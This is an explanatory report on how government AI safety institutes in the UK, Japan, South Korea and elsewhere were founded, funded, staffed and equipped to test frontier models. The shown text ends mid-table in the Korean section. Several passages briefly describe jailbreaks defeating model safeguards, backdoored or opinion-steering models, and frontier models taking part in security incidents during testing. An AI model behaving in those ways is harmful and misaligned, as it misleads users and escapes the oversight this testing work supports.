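# AI safety institutes in Japan, Korea, Singapore, Canada, France and India: how fast they grew and what they can test

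## What the UK built and how later institutes can be measured against it

An AI safety institute is a body that a government sets up or names to study, test or advise on the risks of advanced AI systems. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and India followed between February 2024 and January 2025. Despite their similar names, some of these bodies test AI models with their own engineers, while others mostly write guidance, fund outside researchers or coordinate long-established laboratories. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US Center) that June.

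The tests are usually run on a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, such as those from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, 2024), written by the UK institute's then director and chief technology officer, describes how the institute tests these models. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model to gauge its capabilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model through realistic scenarios. Human uplift studies resemble randomised trials, in which novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI and staff measure whether it helps them. The tests cover cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act without supervision, the strength of a model's safeguards, and effects on society. The institute does not certify or endorse any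 model as safe, and it withholds some results because they contain sensitive material.

### Why governments founded them

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government policy paper that launched the institute, argued that AI companies tested their own products without a common standard and that nobody outside could verify the results. Two months earlier, the institute's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), had said that without a neutral tester, companies were "marking their own homework". The policy paper added that some tests, such as those related to weapons, need secret knowledge that only governments hold, and that a government cannot make good policy for a technology it does not understand. In June 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI.

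The British government launched the institute at the first global AI Safety Summit, which it held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the taskforce and then the institute, lists the summit's results in *AI Safety Institute* (2024). By his count, the Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories, including the United States, China and the EU, who agreed that AI poses significant risks. Nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. Ministers also turned the taskforce, barely five months old, into a permanent institute.

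At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, several governments and the EU signed a statement of intent to build a network of institutes (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*). *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the ten initial members that were to meet in San Francisco that November: the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. India is not on the list. The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK institute coordinates it.

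The reasons so many governments chose the same form are less clear than the timing. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) treat the question as beyond the scope of *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, their study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. One plausible motive is that each government wanted a body it could send to the network's meetings. Singapore, for instance, already had a research centre that could represent it.

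The early institutes had no regulatory powers. In Britain this was deliberate, and the founding paper states that the institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for any decision to release a model. Araujo and colleagues think the lack of powers spared the institutes much bureaucracy and political friction. They also report critics' complaints that the institutes focus on a narrow set of risks, duplicate the work of standards bodies and are close enough to industry to put their impartiality in doubt. The last complaint has some force, because a body without legal powers can test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it.

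### How the UK institute grew

The UK government committed money before it hired staff, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million in April 2023. The taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and became the AI Safety Institute in November. The £100 million may overstate the institute's starting budget, since the taskforce had two other jobs that stayed with the department: finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. Ministers also promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed the money. Araujo and colleagues' comparison of institutes lists the funding as "£100 million until 2030", which wrongly combines the initial sum and the yearly promise into one total.

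Later figures are firmer. The Treasury's June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years ahead, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The AI Security Institute's current web page lists its funding as £66 million per financial year. At that rate £240 million would last a little over three and a half years, so the two figures probably describe the same money. Mint's column *AI oversight* compares these figures with $10 million a year for the US Center.

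In October 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), and the Chancellor confirmed it in the Budget (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). The Treasury did not say over how many years the institute will receive the money, so the annual amount is not yet known. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic took part in security incidents during testing.

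The UK's researchers had computing power early. In 2023 the Prime Minister's data science team helped the taskforce with computing infrastructure, and in the founding paper the government promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a national pool of machines that includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer at Bristol. The institute now says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing. It does not own these machines, and other researchers use them too.

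Hiring was the harder part. At first, Hogarth measured it by his researchers' combined years of experience with frontier AI, not by the number of staff. The total rose from three years in June 2023 to more than 50 within 11 weeks, 150 by November and 168 by January 2024. Early recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, became a research director.

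The taskforce called itself a start-up inside government, but it and its recruits followed the rules of its host body (the ministry, agency, laboratory or university in which an institute sits). Spending went through the usual Treasury controls, and appointments followed the department's policy on conflicts of interest. Hogarth's progress reports give no salaries. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes how rigid promotion structures frustrate staff and how slow security clearance can keep experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing what they know in classified settings. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to give the institute a basis in statute, but the institute's web page still lists it as part of the department.

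Testing still began quickly. On 5 February 2024, three months after the summit, Hogarth announced that staff had started to test unreleased models. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, he wrote that the institute had tested one frontier model, which he did not name, before deployment. The Chancellor had already disclosed this in the Budget. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic worked with the institute on tests during its first year, in which staff evaluated 16 models. By December 2025 the total had passed 30, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025). Neither total separates unreleased models from public ones.

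The sources disagree most about staff size. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a set of Japanese Cabinet Office slides on strengthening Japan's institute, reports that the UK institute had more than 200 staff in September 2025, 90 of them experts, and a target of 300. A New York Times article, which The Star ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), put the workforce at roughly 100. The table compares both with the figures from British official sources.

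| Date | Months since November 2023 | Number | Whom it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 5 before | 1 | frontier AI researchers in the whole department | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| February 2024 | 3 | 23 | technical researchers | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | 6 | over 30 | technical researchers | AI Security Institute |
| September 2025 | 22 | over 200 | all staff, including 90 experts | Japan's Cabinet Office |
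| May 2026 | 30 | roughly 100 | "employees" | The Star |
| Current web page, undated | about 36 | over 100 | technical staff | AI Security Institute |

Hogarth had aimed for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024, but Ilott and Leung's anniversary article gave no headcount, so the figure at twelve months is missing. The newspaper's figure of 90 experts in September 2025 is consistent with the "100+" technical staff on the institute's current page if the newspaper counted only technical staff. The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams of unstated size. If they are about as large as the technical team, the Japanese total of 200 is right. But none of the British sources here confirms either 200 staff or a target of 300, and the newspaper's figure contradicts the total of 200 if it covers all staff. It is safest to say that the institute has more than 100 technical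 staff and an unconfirmed total of about 200. The difference matters for Japan, whose prime minister told her ministers in December 2025 to build an institute of 200 people on the British scale.

### The six that followed, and the "second wave"

Japan founded its AI safety institute in February 2024. In May 2024 Singapore made its Digital Trust Centre, which had opened in 2022, its AI safety institute. Canada and South Korea launched theirs in November 2024, and France and India announced theirs in January 2025.

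These dates mark different kinds of event. Canada promised funding for its institute in April 2024, seven months before the institute existed. In France, a state computing institute and the national metrology laboratory jointly set up an AI Evaluation Center, which the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* dates to July 2024. Comparisons from that year therefore treat France as already having an institute, although the national body was set up half a year later.

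Writers sometimes call the later institutes a "second wave", but they divide the waves differently. Araujo and colleagues put Japan in the first wave with the United Kingdom and the United States, because all three institutes were government bodies with technical staff, a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They thought a second wave might begin with France's summit of February 2025 and give more weight to innovation and the benefits of AI. This could appeal to developing countries, and they cited the debate in India as an example. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* uses "first wave" for the institutes of developed countries, which would also include those of Canada, South Korea and France.

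Grouping Japan with the two pioneers reveals little about what each institute could do. Araujo and colleagues observed in October 2024 that only the UK institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations, and that Japan's had announced it would do no research and development of its own. They expected Japan's institute to adopt tests designed by others. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a British minister, told Parliament in a written answer of March 2026 that similar institutes had arisen around the world "in UK AISI's image" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but how closely they resemble it depends on what one measures.

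### Staff, money and testing ability

Three measures serve for the comparison, and each goes wrong if taken at face value.

Staff figures can combine three kinds of people. Full-time employees work only for the institute. Seconded staff are on loan for a fixed time from another organisation, which keeps them on its payroll. People in concurrent posts also hold another job. Even the British taskforce had some of each. Two founders of a non-profit came on secondment, and Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. The Cabinet Office in Japan says the country's institute has 31 people, including those in concurrent posts.

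Such figures can be compared as full-time equivalents, which are calculated by adding up the share of a working week that each person gives to the institute. The three invented institutes below could each truthfully report 30 staff. Seconded staff work a full week at the institute, and people in concurrent posts give one day in five.

| | Full-time | Seconded | Concurrent | Headcount | Full-time equivalents |
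|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute A | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Institute B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 + 10 + 2 = 22 |
| Institute C | 3 | 2 | 25 | 30 | 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 |

Institute C has a third of the working time of Institute A. If its part-timers work only half a day a week, it drops to 7.5 full-time equivalents. When Institute B's secondments end, it will fall to 12 unless the lenders send replacements, and it will lose the experience of the ten people who leave. Few institutes publish enough to make this calculation, so a headcount is often best read as an upper limit on working time.

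Comparing the institutes' budgets requires knowing whether a government has promised the money or spent it, whether it comes once or every year, and whether it belongs to the institute or to its host. The UK institute has its own budget of £66 million a year. Canada's C$50 million was a promise when the government announced it. The $37 million often cited for Singapore was setup funding for the Digital Trust Centre in 2022, two years before the centre became a safety institute. As the British supercomputers show, a host's resources can matter as much as the budget, but they should be counted separately.

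Testing ability means what an institute can do itself. The five-step scale used to measure it was created for this report, and no government or institute has adopted it.

1. Write guidance. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) publishes a guide to the aspects of safety that developers should evaluate, and another on how to carry out red-teaming.
2. Supply test data. Japan's National Institute of Informatics built datasets for making the output of Japanese-language models safer, and the Japanese institute provides them to other countries under its own name.
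3. Run tests on public models. In April 2024 the UK institute tested publicly available models on cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomy and safeguards. It found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules, could defeat the safeguards.
4. Build its own testing tools. The UK institute wrote Inspect, a software library for running evaluations, and released it free of charge in May 2024. Other governments and some leading AI developers now use it.
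5. Test unreleased models. The UK institute has done this since early 2024, with the developers' consent.

Each step is harder than the one before, but an institute can skip a step. Because Inspect is free, a small team can test public models competently without writing any tools. Unlike the others, the last step takes more than skill and money, because a company has to hand over the model.

An institute's name on a product is also weak evidence that the institute made it. The Japanese institute paid the electronics company NEC and other contractors to develop the tool it released for automatically checking whether a model gives out harmful information. The release therefore doesn't show that the institute has reached the fourth step, and Japan's Cabinet Office cites the use of contractors as one reason for concluding that the institute cannot yet build evaluation tools itself. The same caution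 applies to the datasets in the second step, where the Japanese institute gets credit for supplying data that another laboratory made.

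## Japan's institute and its plan to grow from 30 staff to 100

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of Japan's institute at a meeting of his AI Strategy Council in December 2023, and the institute opened in February 2024. Officials trace its origins to the Bletchley summit and the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 talks on rules for generative AI that Japan started in May 2023.

### A small office under many ministries

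The government placed the Japan AI Safety Institute inside an existing body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), rather than setting up a new agency. The IPA is a public body for computer security and digital skills that answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. According to the institute's overview, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (July 2026), a council of 12 ministries and agencies, including the police, the defence ministry and the health ministry, decides government policy on AI safety. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates AI policy across government, provides the council's secretariat. The institute's director chairs a separate steering committee, where officials and partner bodies discuss the institute's projects.

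The partners are five public research and technology organisations: the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and the IPA itself. Under an agreement that took effect in August 2024, they carry out joint studies with the institute, advise it and help to publicise its work. The agreement does not let the institute direct their researchers. The Cabinet Office's role in the council also does not give it legal authority over the IPA, which later became a point of contention.

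The institute's staff often have other jobs. Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 staff in April 2026, including people who also hold posts at the IPA and RIKEN. The Japan AI Safety Institute's annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), gives about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026. Neither source separates full-time from part-time staff, so the number of full-time equivalents is unknown and could be well below 30. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo Holdings. Less senior staff also seem to hold concurrent posts. In *AI-IRS*, a presentation on handling AI incidents, Nimura (2026) introduces himself as a chief researcher and technology lead at the institute and also gives a position in the IPA's digital engineering department.

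### Two years of guides

In its first two years, the institute mostly produced written guidance, including guides to evaluation and red-teaming. Staff revised both in March 2025. They extended the evaluation guide to multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. They also tried the red-teaming method on a prototype AI system and added the detailed procedure to the red-teaming guide so that a company could repeat it.

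The institute published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems in March 2025. Its guidebook on data quality, which explains how to keep the data behind an AI system accurate, reached version 1.01 that December. In January 2026 the institute published a method for responding to incidents that AI systems cause, and in March a manual for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer. Its staff also help METI update the government's AI guidelines for business and serve on the committees that write international AI standards. More than 30 organisations take part in its working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and the certification of AI systems.

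This is a lot of work for about 30 people, some of them part-time, but nearly all of it is for companies that use AI or build products with it. A firm can learn from the guides what to check, but not whether a particular frontier model would help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

In September 2025 the institute released a free, open-source "evaluation environment" with ready-made tests based on the guides, because many companies could not easily turn the guides into test questions and data. That work takes specialist knowledge and trial and error. The tool is the closest the institute came to building something of its own. The institute then gathered about ten companies in a task force to discuss improvements, and around 100 people came to a public meeting about the tool in February 2026.

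In its annual report, the Japan AI Safety Institute wrote that "we developed" this environment, which is almost certainly the tool that Japan's Cabinet Office attributes to NEC and other contractors. Both accounts can be true, since the institute wrote the guides the tests are based on and presumably specified the tool.

The institute obtained its Japanese-language datasets through its partnership with the National Institute of Informatics. According to the Cabinet Office, the institute could for a long time only use its partners' results, and it began hiring private contractors only recently. In October 2025 the institute launched another shared project, in which outside organisations help design Japanese safety benchmarks and prepare sample data.

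### The Cabinet Office's verdict of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI policy staff of Japan's Cabinet Office presented a draft plan for strengthening the institute. In an annex, they found that the institute lacked the resources and organisation for technical research, and so could neither build evaluation tools itself nor carry out evaluations. They wrote that other countries' institutes, by contrast, had their own test facilities and computing power and examined frontier models before release.

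Officials also said the institute had not become the command centre for the relevant expertise in Japan's national laboratories. They added that it did no work on some questions that matter for national security, such as whether a model has been deliberately built to malfunction, steers its users' opinions or contains a backdoor (a hidden way for an outsider to control it). The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, and concluded that the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies.

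The budget figures support that explanation up to a point. The Cabinet Office listed ¥380 million for the institute from the supplementary budget, a mid-year addition to the regular budget, for fiscal 2024 (April 2024 to March 2025). It compared this with the British institute's initial £100 million, which it converted to about ¥20 billion, and the American institute's $10 million, or about ¥1.5 billion. Japan's sum was about a fiftieth of the British one and a quarter of the American one. The comparison is rough because the £100 million also paid for the British taskforce's other duties. Japan's spending on AI safety also went beyond the ¥380 million. The Cabinet Office's summary of AI spending for fiscal 2025, *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）*, lists ¥600 million for AI safety and names the institute as the central body, although that sum also covers research on countering AI risks.

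The Cabinet Office had an interest in finding that the existing arrangement had failed for lack of resources. In the same paper it discussed acquiring joint control of the institute, and the finding strengthened its case. But METI, which stood to share its control, agreed about the cause. In its January 2026 spending plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), METI also called the institute's staff and budget weak and its safety and security functions insufficient.

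The Japan AI Safety Institute published its own account a week before the Cabinet Office's, and gave further causes that a larger budget would not remove. It wrote that limits on civil servants' pay and conditions make it hard to recruit AI specialists, who are scarce in Japan and abroad. It also described itself as a "virtual organization" whose members work under different rules for handling information and several layers of governance, which makes it hard to act quickly. When Cabinet Office staff consulted the partner bodies and other officials in March 2026, the comments included a request for a regular forum where the partner bodies could speak frankly, and a worry that nobody had a place to discuss Japan's position in international talks. The institute had been running for two years without such meetings.

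### Targets of 60, 200 and 100

Political interest in the institute rose sharply at the end of 2025. On 29 October Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, visited Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, and on the same day his company and the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation. Japan's Cabinet Office lists three main terms:

- sharing information and good practice on evaluating AI models;
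- developing tools and benchmarks that measure what models can do and what risks they pose;
- exchanging views on trends in AI and on future technology.

None of the three commits Anthropic to hand over a model before its release. Takaichi thanked the company for working with the institute, helping with government use of AI and supporting start-ups, and said she hoped it would invest more in Japan. The memorandum was therefore part of a wider commercial and diplomatic relationship. The Cabinet Office mentions no earlier formal link of this kind between the institute and a leading developer.

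Seven weeks later, on 19 December, the governing Liberal Democratic Party's subcommittee on AI demanded far more in an urgent proposal, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). It wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before announcing or releasing them. The institute would work with other public agencies and private firms at first, and later do the testing itself. The party also wanted it to evaluate cybersecurity, since attackers and defenders were both starting to use AI.

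To get there, the subcommittee took the British institute as its benchmark and wanted the Japanese one to grow quickly from 30 people to 60. Every ministry was to second staff, and ministries concerned with digital policy were to second several. The subcommittee also wanted the institute to be able to hire specialists on its own authority, at salaries above civil-service rates. It called for the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervising ministry, and for the Cabinet Office and METI to pay the institute a stable operating grant.

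On the same day Takaichi set a higher target of 200 people, whom ministers were to gather from every ministry, industry and universities. Four days later the cabinet adopted Japan's first AI Basic Plan, in which the government promised to roughly double the institute's staff at once, matching the party's target of 60 rather than the prime minister's.

The Cabinet Office had to turn these numbers into posts. From mid-February 2026 it asked ministries for 13 officials, at roughly the rank of assistant director or section chief, to start between April and July and stay for one or two years. The paper was explicit about what they would do:

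| Work | Secondees requested |
|---|---|
| Running the organisation: planning, accounts, contracts, personnel, dealings with companies | 3 |
| Liaison with institutes abroad | 1 |
| Safety guidelines for sectors such as healthcare and finance, data quality, certification | 5 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Surveys of how people develop and use AI, including misuse | 1 |

None of these posts is described as involving model testing, though the three security officials might take part. The institute would have to hire testers directly, and the Cabinet Office reported that it was recruiting engineers, mostly researchers. If all 13 secondees arrived and nobody left, the institute would have 44 people and need 16 more to reach 60. The secondees would start to leave in the spring of 2027, so the institute would need to replace them to stay at that size.

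Under the roadmap in the April paper, the institute would have 60 people by the end of fiscal 2026 (March 2027) and 100 by the end of fiscal 2028 (March 2029). The roadmap sets no date for reaching the 200 people Takaichi asked for. If the institute kept adding 20 people a year, the rate planned for 2027 to 2029, it would reach 200 in March 2034. Her instruction was worded as an aim, so the roadmap does not strictly contradict it, but officials have so far planned for only half that number.

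If the unconfirmed British total of 200 is right, a Japanese institute of 100 would be half the size of the British one it is modelled on. But those 100 would include guideline writers, ministry officials and perhaps people who also hold other posts, so it could have far fewer than half as many engineers and scientists. The roadmap has no separate target for technical staff.

The Cabinet Office's list of measures in the April paper also left out one of the party's main demands, salaries above civil-service rates. The institute had named pay as an obstacle only a week earlier. The Cabinet Office did propose to make the institute a place where researchers can cooperate easily and advance their careers, and to use the national security clearance system so that staff could handle sensitive information.

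### What the new money is for

Funding rose much faster than staff numbers. The government set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, about 23 times the previous year's ¥380 million. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, this is about £44 million, or two-thirds of what the British institute receives in a year. It is still a small part of Japan's spending on AI. The AI budget for fiscal 2026 is ¥502.7 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, and METI plans to spend ¥387.3 billion of it on a new programme to develop AI models for robots and other machines.

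Japan's Cabinet Office wrote that the institute would use the ¥8.8 billion to develop evaluation tools itself. The planned work includes methods for checking the safety of models' Japanese output, and guidelines and checking tools for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The institute would also commission the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology to research robots that work beside people, and pay for studies of how to evaluate frontier models before release, as a step towards a dedicated test facility.

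Under METI's plan, the Cabinet Office transfers funds to METI, which passes them to the IPA as a grant, and the institute pays private companies to do the work. METI expects a guide to AI agents and a tool for testing the risks specific to them. It also expects three datasets for training and evaluating models, a program that runs evaluations, and a design for a scheme to certify AI systems. The schedule runs to March 2027. METI gives no total, but its plan probably covers only part of the ¥8.8 billion because it leaves out the robot research.

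This arrangement fits poorly with the aim of building tools in-house. Contractors can deliver tools faster than an office of 30 can hire staff, and those tools may be good. But the Cabinet Office had just criticised the institute for relying on others' work, and a larger contract with the same division of labour would repeat the NEC arrangement. Unless the institute's own engineers learn to maintain the tools and interpret their results, it will own a test system but be unable to do the testing itself.

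The Cabinet Office may not want to copy the British institute anyway. Its April paper divided other countries into three types. Britain and the United States build testing ability inside government, the EU and France work through law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and research communities. The paper proposed that Japan combine the strengths of all three. Companies and public laboratories would develop benchmarks together, and the government would keep enough ability to evaluate models with those benchmarks and to help draft rules where needed.

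The first evaluations would test whether frontier models can be misused, for example to make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright. The institute would start with new products from companies that have signed a memorandum with it, so Anthropic's models are likely candidates. It would then move on to AI agents and robots. Staff would also give technical help with government investigations under Article 16 of the 2025 AI Act, under which the Cabinet Office studies harmful uses of AI and advises the companies involved.

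### Developments since April 2026

Strengthening the institute was one of six themes that officials took up in working groups between February and March, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). A draft revision of the AI Basic Plan came out on 19 June. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reported that the draft emphasised the growing risk of cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in mind. The cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July, about half a year after the original, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026).

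*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives the institute a larger role in national security. Staff are to evaluate highly capable frontier models "proactively" to prevent events that threaten the country, and to assess how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. Ministries are to set up a way to use the results in their own rules and guidelines. The government also promises to recruit more technical experts and to prepare an environment for evaluating models. The passage on staffing gives no number, whereas the December plan promised to double the staff. The government describes the institute as "responsible for the technical evaluation of AI models", but the Cabinet Office found in April that the institute could not yet do this.

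The test environment was still unfinished in July, as the government's new plan lists its preparation among the things to be done. This fits the roadmap, under which the institute first builds the environment and later uses it. The institute appears to have reorganised for the change. In March it had six teams, including separate ones for technology, security and standards. By July it had three, for strategy and planning, evaluation research, and safety verification. The new team names are only weak evidence that the institute can do more, and the July overview gives no headcount.

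The government does not appear to have published a staff count since April, when it was 31, or to have said how many of the 13 secondees have arrived or how much of the ¥8.8 billion the institute has spent. It is therefore unclear whether the institute is on course to have 60 people by March 2027.

The Cabinet Office has made little visible progress towards joint control. In April it wrote that this would need a change in the law and that officials should examine the question, along with stable funding, during the spring. The institute's overview of 1 July still lists METI and the Digital Agency as the IPA's supervising ministries, although the accompanying list of member bodies is dated April 2025 and may be out of date. The July plan names the Cabinet Office as the lead ministry for strengthening the institute, which makes it responsible for coordinating the work but does not give it legal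 control of the host.

The institute's share of the next budget is equally unclear. The Cabinet Office's *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026), its August 2026 request for fiscal 2027, includes a new item of ¥100.9 billion to promote AI designed for particular industries. The item covers "safety and risk evaluation" of high-performance AI, among many other things, but it gives no separate amount for that work and does not mention the institute, so it cannot be read as the institute's budget. METI's grant to the IPA would not appear in the Cabinet Office's request anyway. The previous year's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, also from the Cabinet Office, did name the institute in a new item on the secure use of AI agents.

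| Budget | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, supplementary | ¥380 million | the institute |
| Fiscal 2025, regular | ¥600 million | all AI safety work, with the institute as central body |
| Fiscal 2025, supplementary | ¥8.8 billion | strengthening the institute, including contracts with others |
| Fiscal 2026, request | part of ¥3.6 billion | securing AI agents, by the institute and related bodies |
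| Fiscal 2027, request | unstated part of ¥100.9 billion | safety evaluation of high-performance AI, institute not named |

The only two sums in the table that are clearly for the institute come from supplementary budgets, which the government draws up for a particular year and need not repeat. This money is much better suited to funding a tool, a dataset or a test facility than salaries, because an engineer who leaves a company for a public post will want to know who will pay them in the third year. The Liberal Democratic Party had asked for a regular grant partly for this reason, and the institute will need one to keep 100 people until 2029 and beyond.

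## Korea's institute inside a state research laboratory

South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol announced a plan for an AI safety institute on 21 May 2024, in his opening speech at the Seoul summit. According to Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*, a presidential official said it would be a national research institution, but the government was still discussing where to set it up and how to pay for it. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan already had institutes, and Korea wanted to become one of the world's top three countries in AI.

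The institute opened six months later, on 27 November 2024, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory.

### Why the government chose ETRI

Officials visited institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan, took advice from two committees and announced their decision on 18 October. Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported no official reason for choosing ETRI, but the November deadline probably mattered, because ETRI could lend researchers at once and open a new unit without a new law. The National Assembly did not pass the AI Basic Act, which gives the institute its legal basis, until a month after the institute opened.

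ETRI had also wanted to host the institute. In June 2024 its president, Bang Seung-chan, talked about recruiting a leading scholar as director and hinted that it might be Ha Jung-woo, who headed an AI centre at the internet company Naver. Asia Economy's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* linked this ambition to looser rules for public research institutes, which were meant to make hiring talent easier. The post went instead to Kim Myung-joo, a specialist in computer security and digital ethics.

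ETRI, the host laboratory, supplied the institute's first staff and its hiring system. Applicants to the institute still go through ETRI's recruitment site, according to the institute's *AISI Career*. ETRI's organisation chart, *Organization*, lists the institute beside the laboratory's research divisions for computing, telecommunications and other fields. The institute's offices are in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul.

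In return, the institute has to recruit on ETRI's terms. On opening day, Asia Economy's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* described the affiliation as a limitation and reported criticism that the institute had too few people for its work. It compared the institute with its UK counterpart, which then had about 130 staff and reportedly paid salaries of up to ₩200 million (roughly $150,000).

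Hiring rules in the state laboratories have since begun to change. In January 2026 the research council that oversees them announced that it would end "blind" hiring, which hides details such as an applicant's university from recruiters, and open special recruitment to more candidates from March. It also planned bonuses for outstanding researchers from July, according to ZDNet Korea's *국가AI연구소 6월 대전 개소…'AI 연구동료' 시범운영*. These changes could help the institute compete for engineers, but by September any effect on its testing staff was hard to see.

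### Thirty staff planned, six people testing

The October plan called for the institute to open with ten ETRI staff, helped by secondees from other organisations, and to add about 20 new posts from 2025. It opened with eight people from ETRI.

| Date | Number | Whom it counts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, plan | 10, then about 30 | ETRI staff at the opening, then with new posts from 2025 |
| 27 November 2024, actual | 8 | staff on loan from ETRI |
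| January 2025, plan | 18 | staff |
| No date, plan | about 30 | staff |
| September 2026, actual | 7 | the evaluation office only, including 6 technical staff |

The last row comes from data that the science ministry and the institute gave to Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly. Six of the evaluation office's seven members test models, and the seventh deals with law and standards. ZDNet Korea's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026), which reported the data, gave no total staff count for the institute, so it is unclear whether the institute has reached 30 staff.

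On the same day, Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) compared Korea's six testers with 200 people in Britain and 34 in the United States. The British figure counts all staff, only about half of them technical, while the Korean figure counts the testers in a single office. Korea AISI's *Organization* lists three other sections, for fundamental safety research, policy and international work, and research support, whose staff the six do not include. Even so, six is very few for an office that has to cover cyber-attacks, biological risks and the strength of a model's safeguards.

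Pay may not be the only obstacle to hiring more staff. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI testing company ThinkforBL, told ZDNet Korea that Korea has programmes to train AI, semiconductor and security specialists but none for specialists in AI reliability. His company sells such training, so he has a commercial interest in saying so, but the lack of programmes would also explain why new posts are slow to fill.

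The institute's budget for 2026 is ₩8.9 billion, about $6.7 million. Lee's office put the UK institute's budget at about ₩121.6 billion, nearly 14 times as much, and Japan's at more than ₩80 billion after the supplementary budget. The Japanese sum is a one-off. The Korean institute's 2026 budget is about two and a half times what Japan's institute had in fiscal 2024.

The institute is also short of computing power. It uses five servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, and rents two of them from a private cloud company. If each server holds eight GPUs, a common arrangement, the institute has about 40. Lee's office said this was not enough to test models with trillions of parameters properly. The shortage matters most for models that anyone can download, because the institute must run these itself. Developers run their own closed models, and testers can send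 them questions over the internet.

### What the institute has tested

The Korean institute's six evaluators test models themselves, which Japan's institute could not do in April 2026. They check whether models help with hacking or give out dangerous biological information, and whether prompts can bypass their safeguards. Outsiders have had little chance to judge this work because the institute kept its results private from its launch until June 2026, when it promised to publish them gradually, as ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (2026) reported. It promised to include results for both Korean and foreign models, including open-source ones.

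In November 2026, just before the institute's second anniversary, Kim Myung-joo described its work in ZDNet Korea's *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026). He named four pieces of testing work but gave no scores:

| Work | Institute's part | Published detail |
|---|---|---|
| National project to build Korean foundation models | carried out the safety evaluation | no safety scores |
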